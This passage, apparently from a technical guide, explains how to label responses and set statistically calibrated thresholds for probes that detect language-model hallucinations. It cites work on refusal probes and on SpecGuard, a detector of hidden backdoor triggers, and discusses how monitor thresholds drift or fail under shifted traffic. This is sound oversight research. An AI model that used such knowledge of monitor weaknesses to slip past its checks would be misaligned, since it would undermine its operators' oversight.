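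The rule multiplies labelling mistakes in the same way. To test their automatic labeller, Obeso and colleagues had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them. The labeller caught 80.6% of the errors but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly mark at least one entity in 82% of sound responses that contain ten. Reducing that to 2% would require a labeller that wrongly marks only one sound entity in 500. Mistakes probably cluster in certain responses, so the real figure may be lower than 82%, but labels like these still need a further check before they are converted into response labels.

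Claim labels are still useful as working notes, because a labeller has to find the error anyway, and recording it lets a second person check the decision quickly. The exact boundaries of the error matter less. *Enoki* (2026), a paper on a hallucination detector, notes that annotators often mark a whole phrase around an error instead of the few wrong words. In the data for *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of three annotators. Some of that disagreement is about where an error starts and ends, which doesn't affect a response label.

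Labellers also need to know what counts as an error. If a reference answer says only "Canberra" and the response correctly adds that the city lies inland, a labeller who looks for support in the reference marks the addition as hallucinated, while one who looks for false statements doesn't. Valjakka and colleagues call these two standards faithfulness and factual correctness. Faithfulness suits a service that must answer only from supplied documents, and factual correctness suits one that answers general questions. Labellers also need a rule for claims that nobody can confirm, which Obeso and colleagues count as hallucinated. A sensible test is whether the service's operators would want its verifier to stop the response.

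### Who labels, and how often they agree

Raw agreement between labellers is misleading when hallucinations are rare. Two people who each marked a random 10% of responses as hallucinated would agree on 82% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

It is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

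People who judge whole responses usually reach a high kappa. Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers from three small open models by comparing each with a reference and searching other sources when the reference was not enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and kappa was 0.81. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset labelled by subject experts and reviewers, kappa was 0.92 on whether a response was hallucinated and 0.80 on the detailed type of error. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.83 across several languages, but its annotators saw each altered text beside the original, which makes errors easier to spot.

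Two labellers can agree well overall and still disagree about much of a small class. If kappa were 0.81 at the invented service and each labeller marked 10% of the 500 responses as hallucinated, they would disagree on only about 17 responses. But in eight or nine of those, the first labeller would call the response hallucinated and the second would call it sound, which is about one in six of the 50 that the first labeller marked.

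Language models label faster than people but less reliably. Valjakka and colleagues compared several automatic methods, including seven language models acting as judges, with their main annotator. All of the methods agreed with the main annotator substantially less than the second human annotator did, and many marked answers as hallucinated too often. Part of the disagreement came from the instructions, because for most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement improved when the judge had to look for factual errors instead of anything missing from the reference. *AggTruth* (2025) used GPT-4o as its labeller, and a human expert who checked 75 samples agreed with GPT-4o's labels at a kappa of 0.70.

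A small human check of automatic labels can miss errors. In Obeso and colleagues' study, an annotator agreed with 84% of the labels but checked only 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The annotator also saw only entities that the automatic labeller had picked out, so they couldn't find errors the labeller had missed. The labeller sometimes judged claims that the response didn't contain, so the researchers discarded any passage they couldn't match to the response text.

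Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, used no human labels. They labelled answers using text matching, sentence similarity and a 7-billion-parameter judge model, and trained mainly on the judge's labels. This method produces thousands of labels, but a probe can learn the judge's biases along with the signs of hallucination. A separate test set doesn't reveal this problem if the same judge labelled it.

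For 500 responses, it seems reasonable for a language model with search to list the claims and the evidence for each, and for a person to decide the final label. The person should not see the probe's score, because it could bias the labels towards the probe's mistakes. If checking every response is too slow, the person can check all those the model marked as hallucinated and a random sample of the others.

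### What wrong labels do to the threshold

If labellers wrongly mark 2% of the 450 sound responses as hallucinated, nine false entries join the 50 real ones and make up about 15% of the hallucinated class. At the same error rate, they would mislabel only one of the 50 hallucinated responses.

Most of the nine false entries score high, because the probe correctly scores them as sound. At the threshold that misses 10% of real hallucinations, about five real hallucinations and about six false entries score above it. The operator sees 11 misses out of 59, or 19%, and raises the threshold to bring the figure down to 10%. On the bell curves, the new threshold misses only 3% of real hallucinations but flags 52% of sound responses. Verifier calls rise from 35,800 a day to 56,400. The extra calls catch about 690 more hallucinations, at about 30 calls each, but the operator had meant to accept a 10%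 miss rate and avoid those calls.

Overlooked hallucinations are more dangerous. Labellers might overlook five of the 50 hallucinations, and these might be the five with the highest scores, perhaps because fluent, plausible errors are hard for both people and the probe to detect. A threshold that appears to miss 10% of the remaining 45 would then miss nine or ten of the 50, or about 19%.

The simplest remedy is to have a second person recheck all 59 responses marked hallucinated, which is little work, and a random 100 or so of those marked sound. Rechecking only the cases where the label and the probe disagree would bias the labels towards the probe's predictions and make its error rates look too low.

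If a recheck covers only part of the class, the operator can correct the estimate with arithmetic. Let $a$ be the apparent miss rate, $q$ the share of hallucinated labels that are false, and $f$ the false-flag rate. Then

$$\text{true miss rate} \approx \frac{a - q(1 - f)}{1 - q}$$

With $a$ at 19.2%, $q$ at 15.3% and $f$ at 29.8%, this returns the true 10%. It assumes that mislabelled sound responses score like other sound responses. That may not hold, because responses that confuse labellers are probably unusual in other ways. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) develops more formal threshold rules that allow for wrong labels while keeping one error rate under a cap.

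### Which responses to label

The responses should come from the service's own traffic. Planted errors are easier to collect but can be much easier to detect. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a detector that compares a response with its source documents, setting a separate threshold on each dataset to catch 95% of hallucinations. When the hallucinations were answers swapped in from other questions, the detector flagged no sound responses. On RAGTruth, where language models had made the errors on their own, it flagged 88% of sound responses.

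*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with a trained detector. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model had been told to hallucinate, and 66% to 69% on datasets of natural errors. Sinha describes the HaluEval errors as real, and his detector did even worse on them than on RAGTruth. So induced errors aren't easy for every detector to catch, but neither result supports using them to set a threshold for natural errors.

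A random sample of traffic is the simplest choice. Its proportions match those of the service, apart from chance, so every error rate can be estimated directly from counts. But most of the labelling effort goes into sound responses. If the base rate fell to 2%, 500 labels would yield only about ten hallucinations.

Sampling more heavily where errors are likely finds more of them. Chen and colleagues did this for TRIVIA+, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. They kept the questions on which a large model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, and about 35% of the resulting samples were hallucinated. The invented service could use the probe itself and label extra low-scoring responses. But the sample then no longer resembles the traffic, so each response has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If response $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of being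 labelled, its weight is $1/\pi_i$, and

$$\text{estimated miss rate} = \frac{\text{total weight of missed hallucinations}}{\text{total weight of all labelled hallucinations}}$$

Take 10,000 scored responses and the threshold from the first example, which misses 30% of hallucinations and flags 10% of sound responses. The operator labels one in five of the responses at or below the threshold and one in 50 of those above it. On average, this gives:

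| Score | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled sound | Weight | Estimated hallucinated in all 10,000 | Estimated sound in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the threshold | 140 | 180 | 5 | 700 | 900 |
| Above the threshold | 6 | 162 | 50 | 300 | 8,100 |

The weighted miss rate is 300/1,000, or 30%, which is correct. Without the weights, it would be 6/146, or 4%. If the operator had labelled only low-scoring responses, the measured rate would be zero, because the sample would contain no missed hallucinations. The verifier's labels after launch have the same defect, because the verifier checks only flagged responses.

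The weights remove the bias, but the estimate now depends on six responses, each standing for 50. If the sample had happened to include three instead of six, the estimate would be 18%, and with nine it would be 39%. A plain random sample of 488 responses would give a steadier miss rate, because although it would contain fewer hallucinations overall, about 49, about 15 of them would be above the threshold.

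Extra low-scoring responses help train a probe or measure how many hallucinations the verifier catches, but they are a poor way to measure what the probe misses. An operator who wants to concentrate labels in one part of the range would do better to choose the band just above the likely threshold, using the same weighting and still labelling some responses from every other part. For a first threshold, random sampling is hard to improve on and much less prone to mistakes than weighted sampling.

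### How many labels it takes to train the probe

A few hundred labels can be enough to train a useful detector. In *Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs*, Belikova, Polev and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on a language model's activations and attention patterns, using between 50 and 1,000 labelled answers. They report that performance rises sharply up to 250 examples and then levels off. Their AUROCs on three question-answering datasets suggest a slower rise after that point, not a stop:

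| Training examples | EManual | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.525 | 0.694 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.557 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| 250 | 0.590 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| 500 | 0.605 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| 1,000 | 0.643 | 0.799 | not tested |

Increasing the number of examples from 250 to 1,000 raised the score by 0.034 on ExpertQA and 0.052 on EManual, where the detector was still weak. Many of the classifiers also used a heavily compressed version of the activations, with 30 numbers for each type of feature, so a linear probe that uses thousands of activations directly may need more examples.

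Unlabelled responses can replace some of the labelled ones. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) starts from 32 labelled examples, predicts labels for a larger pool of responses and retrains on its most confident predictions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it reached an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.855 with full labelling. The method adds a learned vector to the model's activations to separate truthful responses from hallucinated ones, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a plain linear probe.

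The type of training response can matter more than the number of responses. Obeso and colleagues found that, when tested on long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC than probes trained on long answers, however many examples they trained on. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

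All of these studies measure ranking, so they don't show how many labels a threshold needs. That depends mainly on the number of hallucinated responses in the calibration set, and 250 random responses from the invented service would contain only about 25. It is also easier to use another model's responses for training than for setting the threshold. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on labelled responses from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of the result from training on Mistral's own responses. They have published their labelled data. An operator could train on public labels like these and keep its own 500 labels for the threshold, which has to be set using scores from the deployed system.

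## Setting the threshold from a few hundred labels

The operator of the invented service has 500 labelled responses, 50 hallucinated and 450 sound, and wants the probe to miss at most 10% of hallucinations. The operator uses only the hallucinated responses to choose a threshold that meets this cap, because a sound response can't be a missed hallucination. The operator then counts how many of the sound responses that threshold falsely flags.

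The threshold depends on how many of the 50 hallucinated responses may score above it and so be missed. Five seems a natural choice because it is 10% of 50. Stricter rules allow only four misses, or only one, because these 50 may happen to be easier to catch than most.

### Three rules for a 10% cap

#### The plain empirical rule

The simplest rule applies the cap to the calibration set itself.

1. Sort the 50 hallucinated responses by score, highest first.
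2. Take 10% of 50, which allows 5 misses.
3. Set the threshold at the sixth-highest score. The probe then flags 45 of the 50 and misses the 5 that score above the threshold.

On average, this rule slightly exceeds the cap. If a new hallucinated response is exchangeable with the 50 in the calibration set, meaning that nothing distinguishes it from them, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The probe misses it if it lands in one of the top six, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%.

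Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, used a simple rule of this kind to decide which answers a model should withhold. They capped the share of hallucinations among the answers the model gave, not the miss rate. At the invented service, a 10% miss rate corresponds to a share of only about 1.6%. For Ministral 8B on new biomedical questions, the share stayed well above strict targets when the score measured only the model's uncertainty, but came much closer when they added a probe that predicts whether the answer is correct. Part of the gap may come from cases where no threshold met the target, because the researchers then used the model's overall error rate as the result.

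#### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adds the next response to the count and treats it as a miss.

1. Sort the 50 hallucinated responses by score, highest first.
2. Find the largest number of misses that satisfies the inequality below, where $n$ is the number of hallucinated responses. Four misses give 5/51, or 9.8%, and five give 11.8%, so the rule allows four.
3. Set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. The probe then flags 46 of the 50.

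$$\frac{\text{misses} + 1}{n + 1} \le 10\%$$

The inequality comes from the same ranking argument. With the threshold at the fifth-highest score, the probe misses a new hallucinated response only if that response ranks in the top five of the 51. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) derives a threshold for camera alarms this way, using only images that contain fire or smoke.

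#### The Neyman-Pearson order-statistic rule

An operator who wants to be confident about this particular threshold, and not only about the average, needs a stricter rule.

1. Sort the 50 hallucinated responses by score, highest first.
2. For each possible number of misses $m$, starting from 0, calculate the probability below.
3. Take the largest $m$ for which the probability is at most 5%. Here it is 1.
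4. Set the threshold at the second-highest score. The probe then flags 49 of the 50.

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{50}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\, 0.9^{\,50-j}$$

Let the 10% point be the score that exactly 10% of all hallucinated responses exceed. A threshold below this point misses too many hallucinations. The second-highest of the 50 scores can fall below the 10% point only if at most one of the 50 lies above it. Each response has a 10% chance of lying above it, so the chance that none does is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, and the chance that exactly one does is $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{49}$, or 2.9%, for a total of 3.4%. Allowing two misses would raise the total to 11%, which is over the limit.

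### What the guarantees promise and what they cost

If 1,000 services like the invented one each used conformal risk control to set a threshold from their own 50 hallucinated responses, their true miss rates would average 9.8%, but about 430 services would have a rate above 10%. This can happen because the guarantee limits the average miss rate over possible calibration sets, not the rate for each set. With the Neyman-Pearson rule, only about 34 services would have a rate above 10%.

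| Rule | Misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate is above 10% | Range that holds the true miss rate 95% of the time | False-flag rate | Verifier calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain empirical | 5 | 11.8% | 62% | 4.5% to 22% | 27% | 32,700 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9.8% | 43% | 3.3% to 19% | 30% | 36,200 |
| Neyman-Pearson | 1 | 3.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% to 11% | 48% | 52,700 |

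The miss-rate columns hold for any probe whose scores have no ties. The last two columns use the normal curves for an AUROC of 0.90 and show the rates at each rule's average miss rate. The false-flag rates averaged over possible calibration sets are slightly higher, about 28%, 32% and 52%, because false flags increase faster and faster as the miss rate falls.

Being 95% confident of meeting the cap therefore takes about 16,500 more verifier calls a day than meeting it on average. The extra calls are worth it for an operator who has promised a customer a miss rate below 10%. Other operators could afford them too, since they add about 5% to the daily cost at the prices assumed earlier for the cost rule. The plain rule is a poor choice here because its miss rate exceeds the cap more often than not.

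The calibration set can also test a threshold chosen beforehand. If the probe misses 5 of the 50 hallucinations at that threshold, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 3% to 22%. The chance of 5 or more misses is only 2.5% at the lower end, as is the chance of 5 or fewer at the upper end. In daily traffic, that means about 330 to 2,180 missed hallucinations. The false-flag rate is much less uncertain because it is estimated from 450 responses. If the probe flags 135 of them, the interval is roughly 26% to 34%.

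#### Average results in practice

Sandireddy tested the average guarantee on two public fire and smoke detectors, using three ways to turn each detector's output into a score. He repeatedly split a set of 4,306 images in half at random, set the threshold on one half and measured errors on the other. With caps of 10%, 5% and 1%, the average miss rate over 200 splits was at or just below the cap in all 18 combinations of detector, score and cap. Results from single splits varied by about one percentage point, so some exceeded the cap. A fixed threshold of 0.5 missed 17.3% of fires and smoke with one detector and 8.4% with the other.

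Lowering the cap from 5% to 1% raised the false alarm rate from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%. Some images of distant fires or thin smoke scored zero because the detector found nothing in them, so no threshold can separate them from empty scenes. A probe would have the same problem with hallucinations that leave no trace in the activations.

#### What the cap leaves out

A probe that meets a cap on the share of all hallucinations missed can still miss a larger share of one kind. At Sandireddy's 5% cap, the detectors caught nearly all images with both fire and smoke but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. The hypothetical probe could meet its 10% cap overall while missing a quarter of made-up citations. Fifty hallucinated responses are too few to check each kind separately.

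The cap on missed hallucinations can be a share of all responses or of only the hallucinated ones. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used conformal risk control to flag unsupported sentences in medical summaries. It capped the share of all documents with an unflagged hallucination at 15%, counting documents that had no hallucinations in the total. On five datasets, the share averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% while the system flagged 8% to 24% of sentences. At the invented service, only 10% of responses are hallucinated, so the probe could meet a 10% cap of this type without flagging anything. The equivalent of a 10% miss rate is a cap of 1% of all responses. Applied to the full 500, the formula becomes (misses + 1)/501 ≤ 1%, which again allows four misses.

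All these guarantees assume that the labels are correct and that live traffic resembles the calibration set. They also don't limit false flags. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applied conformal risk control to a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. When the score was too weak to recognise hazards from unfamiliar families, the rule met its cap on missed hazards by flagging every order.

### How many hallucinated responses the operator needs

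The strictest possible threshold flags every hallucinated response in the calibration set. If the true miss rate were equal to the cap $\alpha$, the probability of seeing no misses among $n$ hallucinated responses would be $(1-\alpha)^n$. To certify the cap with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 5%:

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

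Conformal risk control needs fewer labels because it guarantees only that the average miss rate stays within the cap. Even with no misses, its formula gives 1/(n + 1), so the cap can't be set lower than that.

| Cap on the miss rate | Fewest hallucinated responses for 95% confidence | Random labels that contain this many on average, at a 10% base rate | Fewest hallucinated responses for the average guarantee |
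|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 99 |

The operator's 50 hallucinated responses are enough for the 10% cap at 95% confidence, but not for the lower ones. Even if a threshold flags all 50, the operator can conclude only that the miss rate is below 5.8%. The counts of random labels are averages, so a sample of 290 will often contain fewer than 29 hallucinations. For a 95% chance of finding at least 29, the operator would need to label about 380 responses. If the base rate fell to 2%, the average number of labels needed to find 29 hallucinations would rise from 290 to 1,450.

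It is usually worth collecting more labels than the minimum, because they allow a less cautious threshold. With 1,000 random labels instead of 500, the Neyman-Pearson rule would allow 4 misses in about 100 hallucinated responses, and the false-flag rate on the normal curves would fall from 48% to 44%. With 5,000 labels, it would allow 38 misses in about 500, and the false-flag rate would be 35%. That would mean about 12,200 fewer verifier calls a day than with the threshold from 500 labels. More labels can't push the false-flag rate below 30% at this cap, because 30% is the probe's false-flag rate when its true miss rate is 10%.

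### Turning scores into probabilities

None of these rules requires the scores to be probabilities, but the cutoff in the cost rule is a probability. Three common methods use labelled responses to convert raw scores into probabilities.

Platt scaling takes the probe's raw sum $z$, before the sigmoid, multiplies it by one number and adds another:

$$\Pr(\text{sound}) = \sigma(Az + B)$$

It sets $A$ and $B$ to the values that make the observed labels most probable. For the invented service's normal curves, the correct values are about 1.81 and 0.55, with $z$ measured in standard deviations from the centre of the hallucinated curve. At the threshold of 1.28, these values give a 94.7% chance that the response is sound, which matches the 5.3% chance of hallucination calculated earlier.

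Temperature scaling fits one number, a temperature $T$, and divides the raw sum $z$ by it, so the probability is $\sigma(z/T)$. A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. This can correct a probe that is generally too confident or too cautious, but not one trained on the wrong base rate. Suppose the operator trained the probe on equal numbers of hallucinated and sound responses, but real traffic has nine sound responses for every hallucinated one. A response that scores 0.5 would have an even chance of being sound in the training data, but a 90% chance in traffic. Temperature scaling can't change that score, because 0.5 corresponds to $z = 0$ and zero divided by any temperature is zero. Platt scaling can correct it by adding about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, to the sum.

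Isotonic regression sorts the responses by score and finds the step function that best fits the labels without going down, so it doesn't assume a particular curve. Suppose six responses, in order of increasing score, have the labels hallucinated, hallucinated, sound, hallucinated, sound and sound. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method merges them, and the probabilities of being sound become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can follow a curve that Platt scaling would miss if there is plenty of data. With only 50 hallucinated responses, the steps depend heavily on a few labels, and some probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1. Platt scaling looks like the safer choice for the invented service.

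Rescaling doesn't make a probe better at finding hallucinations. Any strictly increasing function, such as halving every score in the earlier example, keeps the responses in the same order, so the AUROC and every available pair of miss rate and false-flag rate stay the same. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when $A$ is positive. Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing. Its flat steps give different responses the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

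#### A probe pipeline with both steps

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, used Platt scaling before setting thresholds for a linear probe. The probe predicts whether a language model should refuse a prompt, not whether it is hallucinating, so high scores mean "refuse". It reads the prompt's last token at the model's final layer.

The probe was trained on 1,188 prompts and then frozen. Another 175 prompts were used to fit Platt scaling and to set a limit on how far a prompt's activations can be from the training data. Beyond that limit, the system ignores the probe. A further 175 prompts, 100 of them harmful and 75 harmless but sensitive, were used to set two thresholds. At most 5% of harmful prompts should score at or below the lower threshold, and at most 5% of harmless ones at or above the upper threshold. Both thresholds are set with the ranking formula from conformal risk control,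 which allows four errors in 100 harmful prompts. The system changes the model's response only when the score contradicts it, for example when the model has answered a prompt that scores above the upper threshold.

The three models needed different thresholds even after Platt scaling. The thresholds were 0.39 and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.57 and 0.69 for Llama-3.2-3B. Among prompts that only the probe scores, Platt scaling doesn't affect which ones these thresholds select. It probably matters more for combining the probe with handwritten rules, which give clear cases a fixed score of 0.05 or 0.95 on the same scale.

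The system refused more harmful prompts in all nine combinations of model and test set. However, it also replaced between 1% and 12% of the models' answers to harmless prompts with refusals, depending on the combination. The 5% cap applies across all harmless prompts like those used for calibration, so the rate for a particular subset or test set can be much higher without contradicting it.

### An experiment with email filters

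The best direct comparison of these methods tests email classifiers, not probes, and caps false alarms instead of misses. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) collected 39,935 public emails and used three language models to score how suspicious each one was. They trained BERT on 26,202 of the emails and prompted the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. The target was to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails.

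They set thresholds on a validation set of 3,742 emails using raw scores, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, and compared these with a conformal threshold set on 2,000 other legitimate emails. With the classes swapped, the conformal formula above allows 19 false alarms in 2,000, because (19 + 1)/2,001 is just under 1%. The table shows the results on 7,991 test emails, about half of them phishing or spam.

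| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, raw threshold | False alarms, conformal threshold | Phishing and spam caught, raw threshold | Phishing and spam caught, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Conformal calibration kept false alarms below the target for all three scorers. For GPT-4o, the threshold that achieved this missed nearly half of the phishing and spam, so Bista and colleagues would reject that scorer for this purpose. Temperature scaling gave the same results as the raw threshold for all three. Isotonic regression also matched the raw threshold for Claude and GPT-4o, but it raised BERT's false alarms to 1.3%.

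The large differences come from coarse scores. Claude used only 11 values, such as 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, and many emails shared each one. A threshold has to flag all the emails with a given score or none of them, so the false-alarm rate moves in jumps. With Claude, it could be 0.8% or 4.0% but nothing in between. Tightening the target from 5% to 1% did not change Claude's conformal threshold, and GPT-4o's was the same for all targets from 0.1% to 1%.

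The raw threshold for Claude was probably so far off because it ignored ties. It took the score at the top 1% and then flagged every email that shared it. Chance can't explain the error. If 4% of legitimate emails score that high, about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set should have done so, and counting them would have ruled the threshold out. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for counting ties correctly than for the conformal formula. A linear probe produces finely graded scores, more like BERT's, for which the two methods nearly agreed. Rounding probe scores to one decimal place, or asking a model to state its confidence in words, would create the same problem with ties that Claude's scores had.

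Finer scores helped more than any rescaling. Bista and colleagues had GPT-4o score every email three times with some randomness and averaged the results. This gave 105 distinct scores, compared with 33 from a single random run, and raised the share of phishing and spam caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false alarms stayed at about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random caught 80.0% with 1.1% false alarms, but 17.2% of GPT-4o's decisions then depended on a random number, so identical emails could be treated differently, which would be hard to explain to a user.

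To measure how much the size of the calibration set matters, they drew smaller samples from the 2,000 legitimate emails and set BERT's threshold on each.

| Legitimate emails used for calibration | False alarms, mean and standard deviation | Phishing and spam caught, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 99.5% ± 0.1 |

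The average barely changes, but a threshold set from 100 emails can easily break the 1% cap. Only one sample can be drawn using all 2,000 emails, so the spread at that size can't be measured. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples for a 1% cap. A 10% cap needs far fewer.

False alarms could also exceed the cap when the calibration emails came from a different source than the test emails. BERT's false alarm rate rose to 2.1% when its threshold was set on legitimate emails from the company Enron and tested on those from another collection, SpamAssassin. GPT-4o reached 1.7% when the two collections were swapped, while Claude stayed below 1% both ways. A change of source can double the false alarm rate without any change to the classifier, and live traffic carries the same risk.

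### Trying many thresholds or layers on the same labels

The Neyman-Pearson rule holds for one probe, fixed in advance. Suppose the operator applies it to probes at ten layers and keeps the one with the fewest false flags. Each threshold has a 3.4% chance of missing more than 10% of hallucinations. If the ten were independent, there would be a 29% chance that at least one missed that many. Choosing the probe with the fewest false flags favors thresholds that miss too many hallucinations, because a threshold that is too low also produces few false flags.

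The same thing happens when an operator sets a threshold by the rule, dislikes the 48% false-flag rate and lowers the threshold until the numbers look acceptable. The simplest protection is to make such choices on other data and use the 50 hallucinated responses only once. Chang and colleagues fixed their layer before the evaluation and kept it, even though an earlier layer of Qwen2.5-3B turned out to rank prompts slightly better (AUROC 0.988 against 0.982).

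Operators who need to compare several settings on the same labels can use Learn-then-Test, which treats each setting as unsafe until the data show otherwise. The operator calculates a p-value for each setting, which here is the probability of seeing that few misses or fewer if the true miss rate were exactly 10%. With 50 hallucinated responses, no misses give a p-value of 0.5%, one gives 3.4%, two give 11% and three give 25%. The operator can certify a setting if its p-value is low enough, but the cutoff has to account for the number of settings tested.

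One way to do this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of settings. With ten layers and one threshold at each, every p-value has to be at most 0.5%. Even with no misses in 50 hallucinated responses, the p-value is 0.515%, so the operator would need at least 51 to certify any setting.

Correcting for more possible thresholds weakens the guarantee. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, wanted at most 10% of the claims that a model makes about an image to be unsupported. They had 400 labelled prompts and up to 20,000 possible thresholds, and correcting for all of them loosened the cap they could guarantee from 10% to 17%. They needed the correction because their error rate can go up or down as the threshold moves. Removing a correct claim, for example, raises the share of wrong ones among the rest.

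Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this loss when the operator knows roughly which settings are safest. Before looking at the labels, the operator lists the settings from safest to riskiest. They then test each one in order at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. Suppose the thresholds are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the probe misses 0, 1, 1 and 3 of the 50 hallucinated responses. The p-values are 0.5%, 3.4%, 3.4% and 25%, so the operator can certify the thresholds down to 0.85. With a Bonferroni correction for four tests, they could have certified only 0.95. Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction because the operator can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance. For a single probe, this gives the same result as the Neyman-Pearson rule, which allows at most one miss here.

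The method is more useful when two thresholds must be set together. Bedi and colleagues used it to find important sentences that a medical summary had left out. Their system showed a source sentence to the clinician only if its importance score and its score for being absent from the summary each passed its own threshold. They tested up to 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that showed the most sentences. Setting one threshold first and adding the other later could have broken the guarantee, because the second threshold hides some omissions that the first alone would have shown.

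Learn-then-Test can also limit false alarms and missed failures at the same time, though sometimes it finds no threshold that meets both limits. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a probe that reads the activations of a model controlling a robot and predicts when the robot is about to fail. They required both limits to hold with 90% confidence. Depending on the limits, the method found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. When it found one, both limits held on new attempts at familiar tasks. A conformal method that always returned a threshold met its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of runs.

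For the invented service, a search for a threshold with a miss rate of at most 10% and a false-flag rate of at most 20% would almost always find none. On the normal curves, a threshold that misses 10% of hallucinations flags 30% of sound responses, so the operator would have to relax one of the limits or train a better probe.

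## How a miscalibrated threshold shows itself and how to correct it

A threshold keeps its error rates only while new responses have scores distributed like those in the calibration set. Suppose a software update raises the raw sum of every response by half a standard deviation. The responses stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.90, but the share of hallucinations missed at the same threshold rises from 10% to 22%. If the update instead lowers every sum by the same amount, the miss rate falls to 4%, but verifier calls rise from 35,800 to 53,500 a day.

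### Why the error rates change

#### A different mix of topics

The miss rate of the whole service is an average over topics, so it can change even if the probe scores each topic as before. Suppose the threshold misses 5% of hallucinations about billing and 25% of those about law. If three quarters of all hallucinations concern billing and the rest concern law, the overall miss rate is 10%. If users ask more legal questions and law comes to account for half of all hallucinations, the rate rises to 15%. A shift toward billing questions would lower it.

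Reliable responses on a new topic can also score differently from those on earlier topics. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detectors for prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training, warns that developers usually set thresholds on curated harmless prompts, while real users write quite different ones. As a result, the false-alarm rate in deployment can be far from the intended one.

A detector often still ranks inputs well when the traffic changes. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that uses a signal called the acceptance rate to find hidden triggers in language models. The acceptance rate is low when a trigger is present, but it is also lower on ordinary summaries than on structured tasks, so a threshold set on structured tasks would flag too many harmless summaries. Even on a difficult set of summaries, the AUROC was 0.874. *SpecGuard* recommends resetting the threshold on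 representative traffic rather than training a new detector for every dataset.

#### Longer responses

The effect of length depends on how the probe pools its token scores. Take a probe that uses the lowest token score, and suppose each token in a sound response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring at or below the threshold. If the tokens were independent, the chance of flagging a sound response with $n$ tokens would be

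$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

If token scores were independent, the false flag rate would be 30% for responses of 350 tokens, 50% for 700 and 75% for 1,400. Low scores tend to cluster in the same passage, so the actual rate should rise more slowly. It still rises with length, because this probe uses the minimum score, which an extra token can lower but never raise.

A mean has the opposite problem. Suppose reliable tokens score 0.90 on average, and the 20 tokens of a false sentence average 0.30. In a response of 100 tokens, the mean is (80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.30)/100 = 0.78, so a threshold of 0.80 flags the response. In a response of 1,000 tokens with the same false sentence, the mean is 0.888, and the probe misses it.

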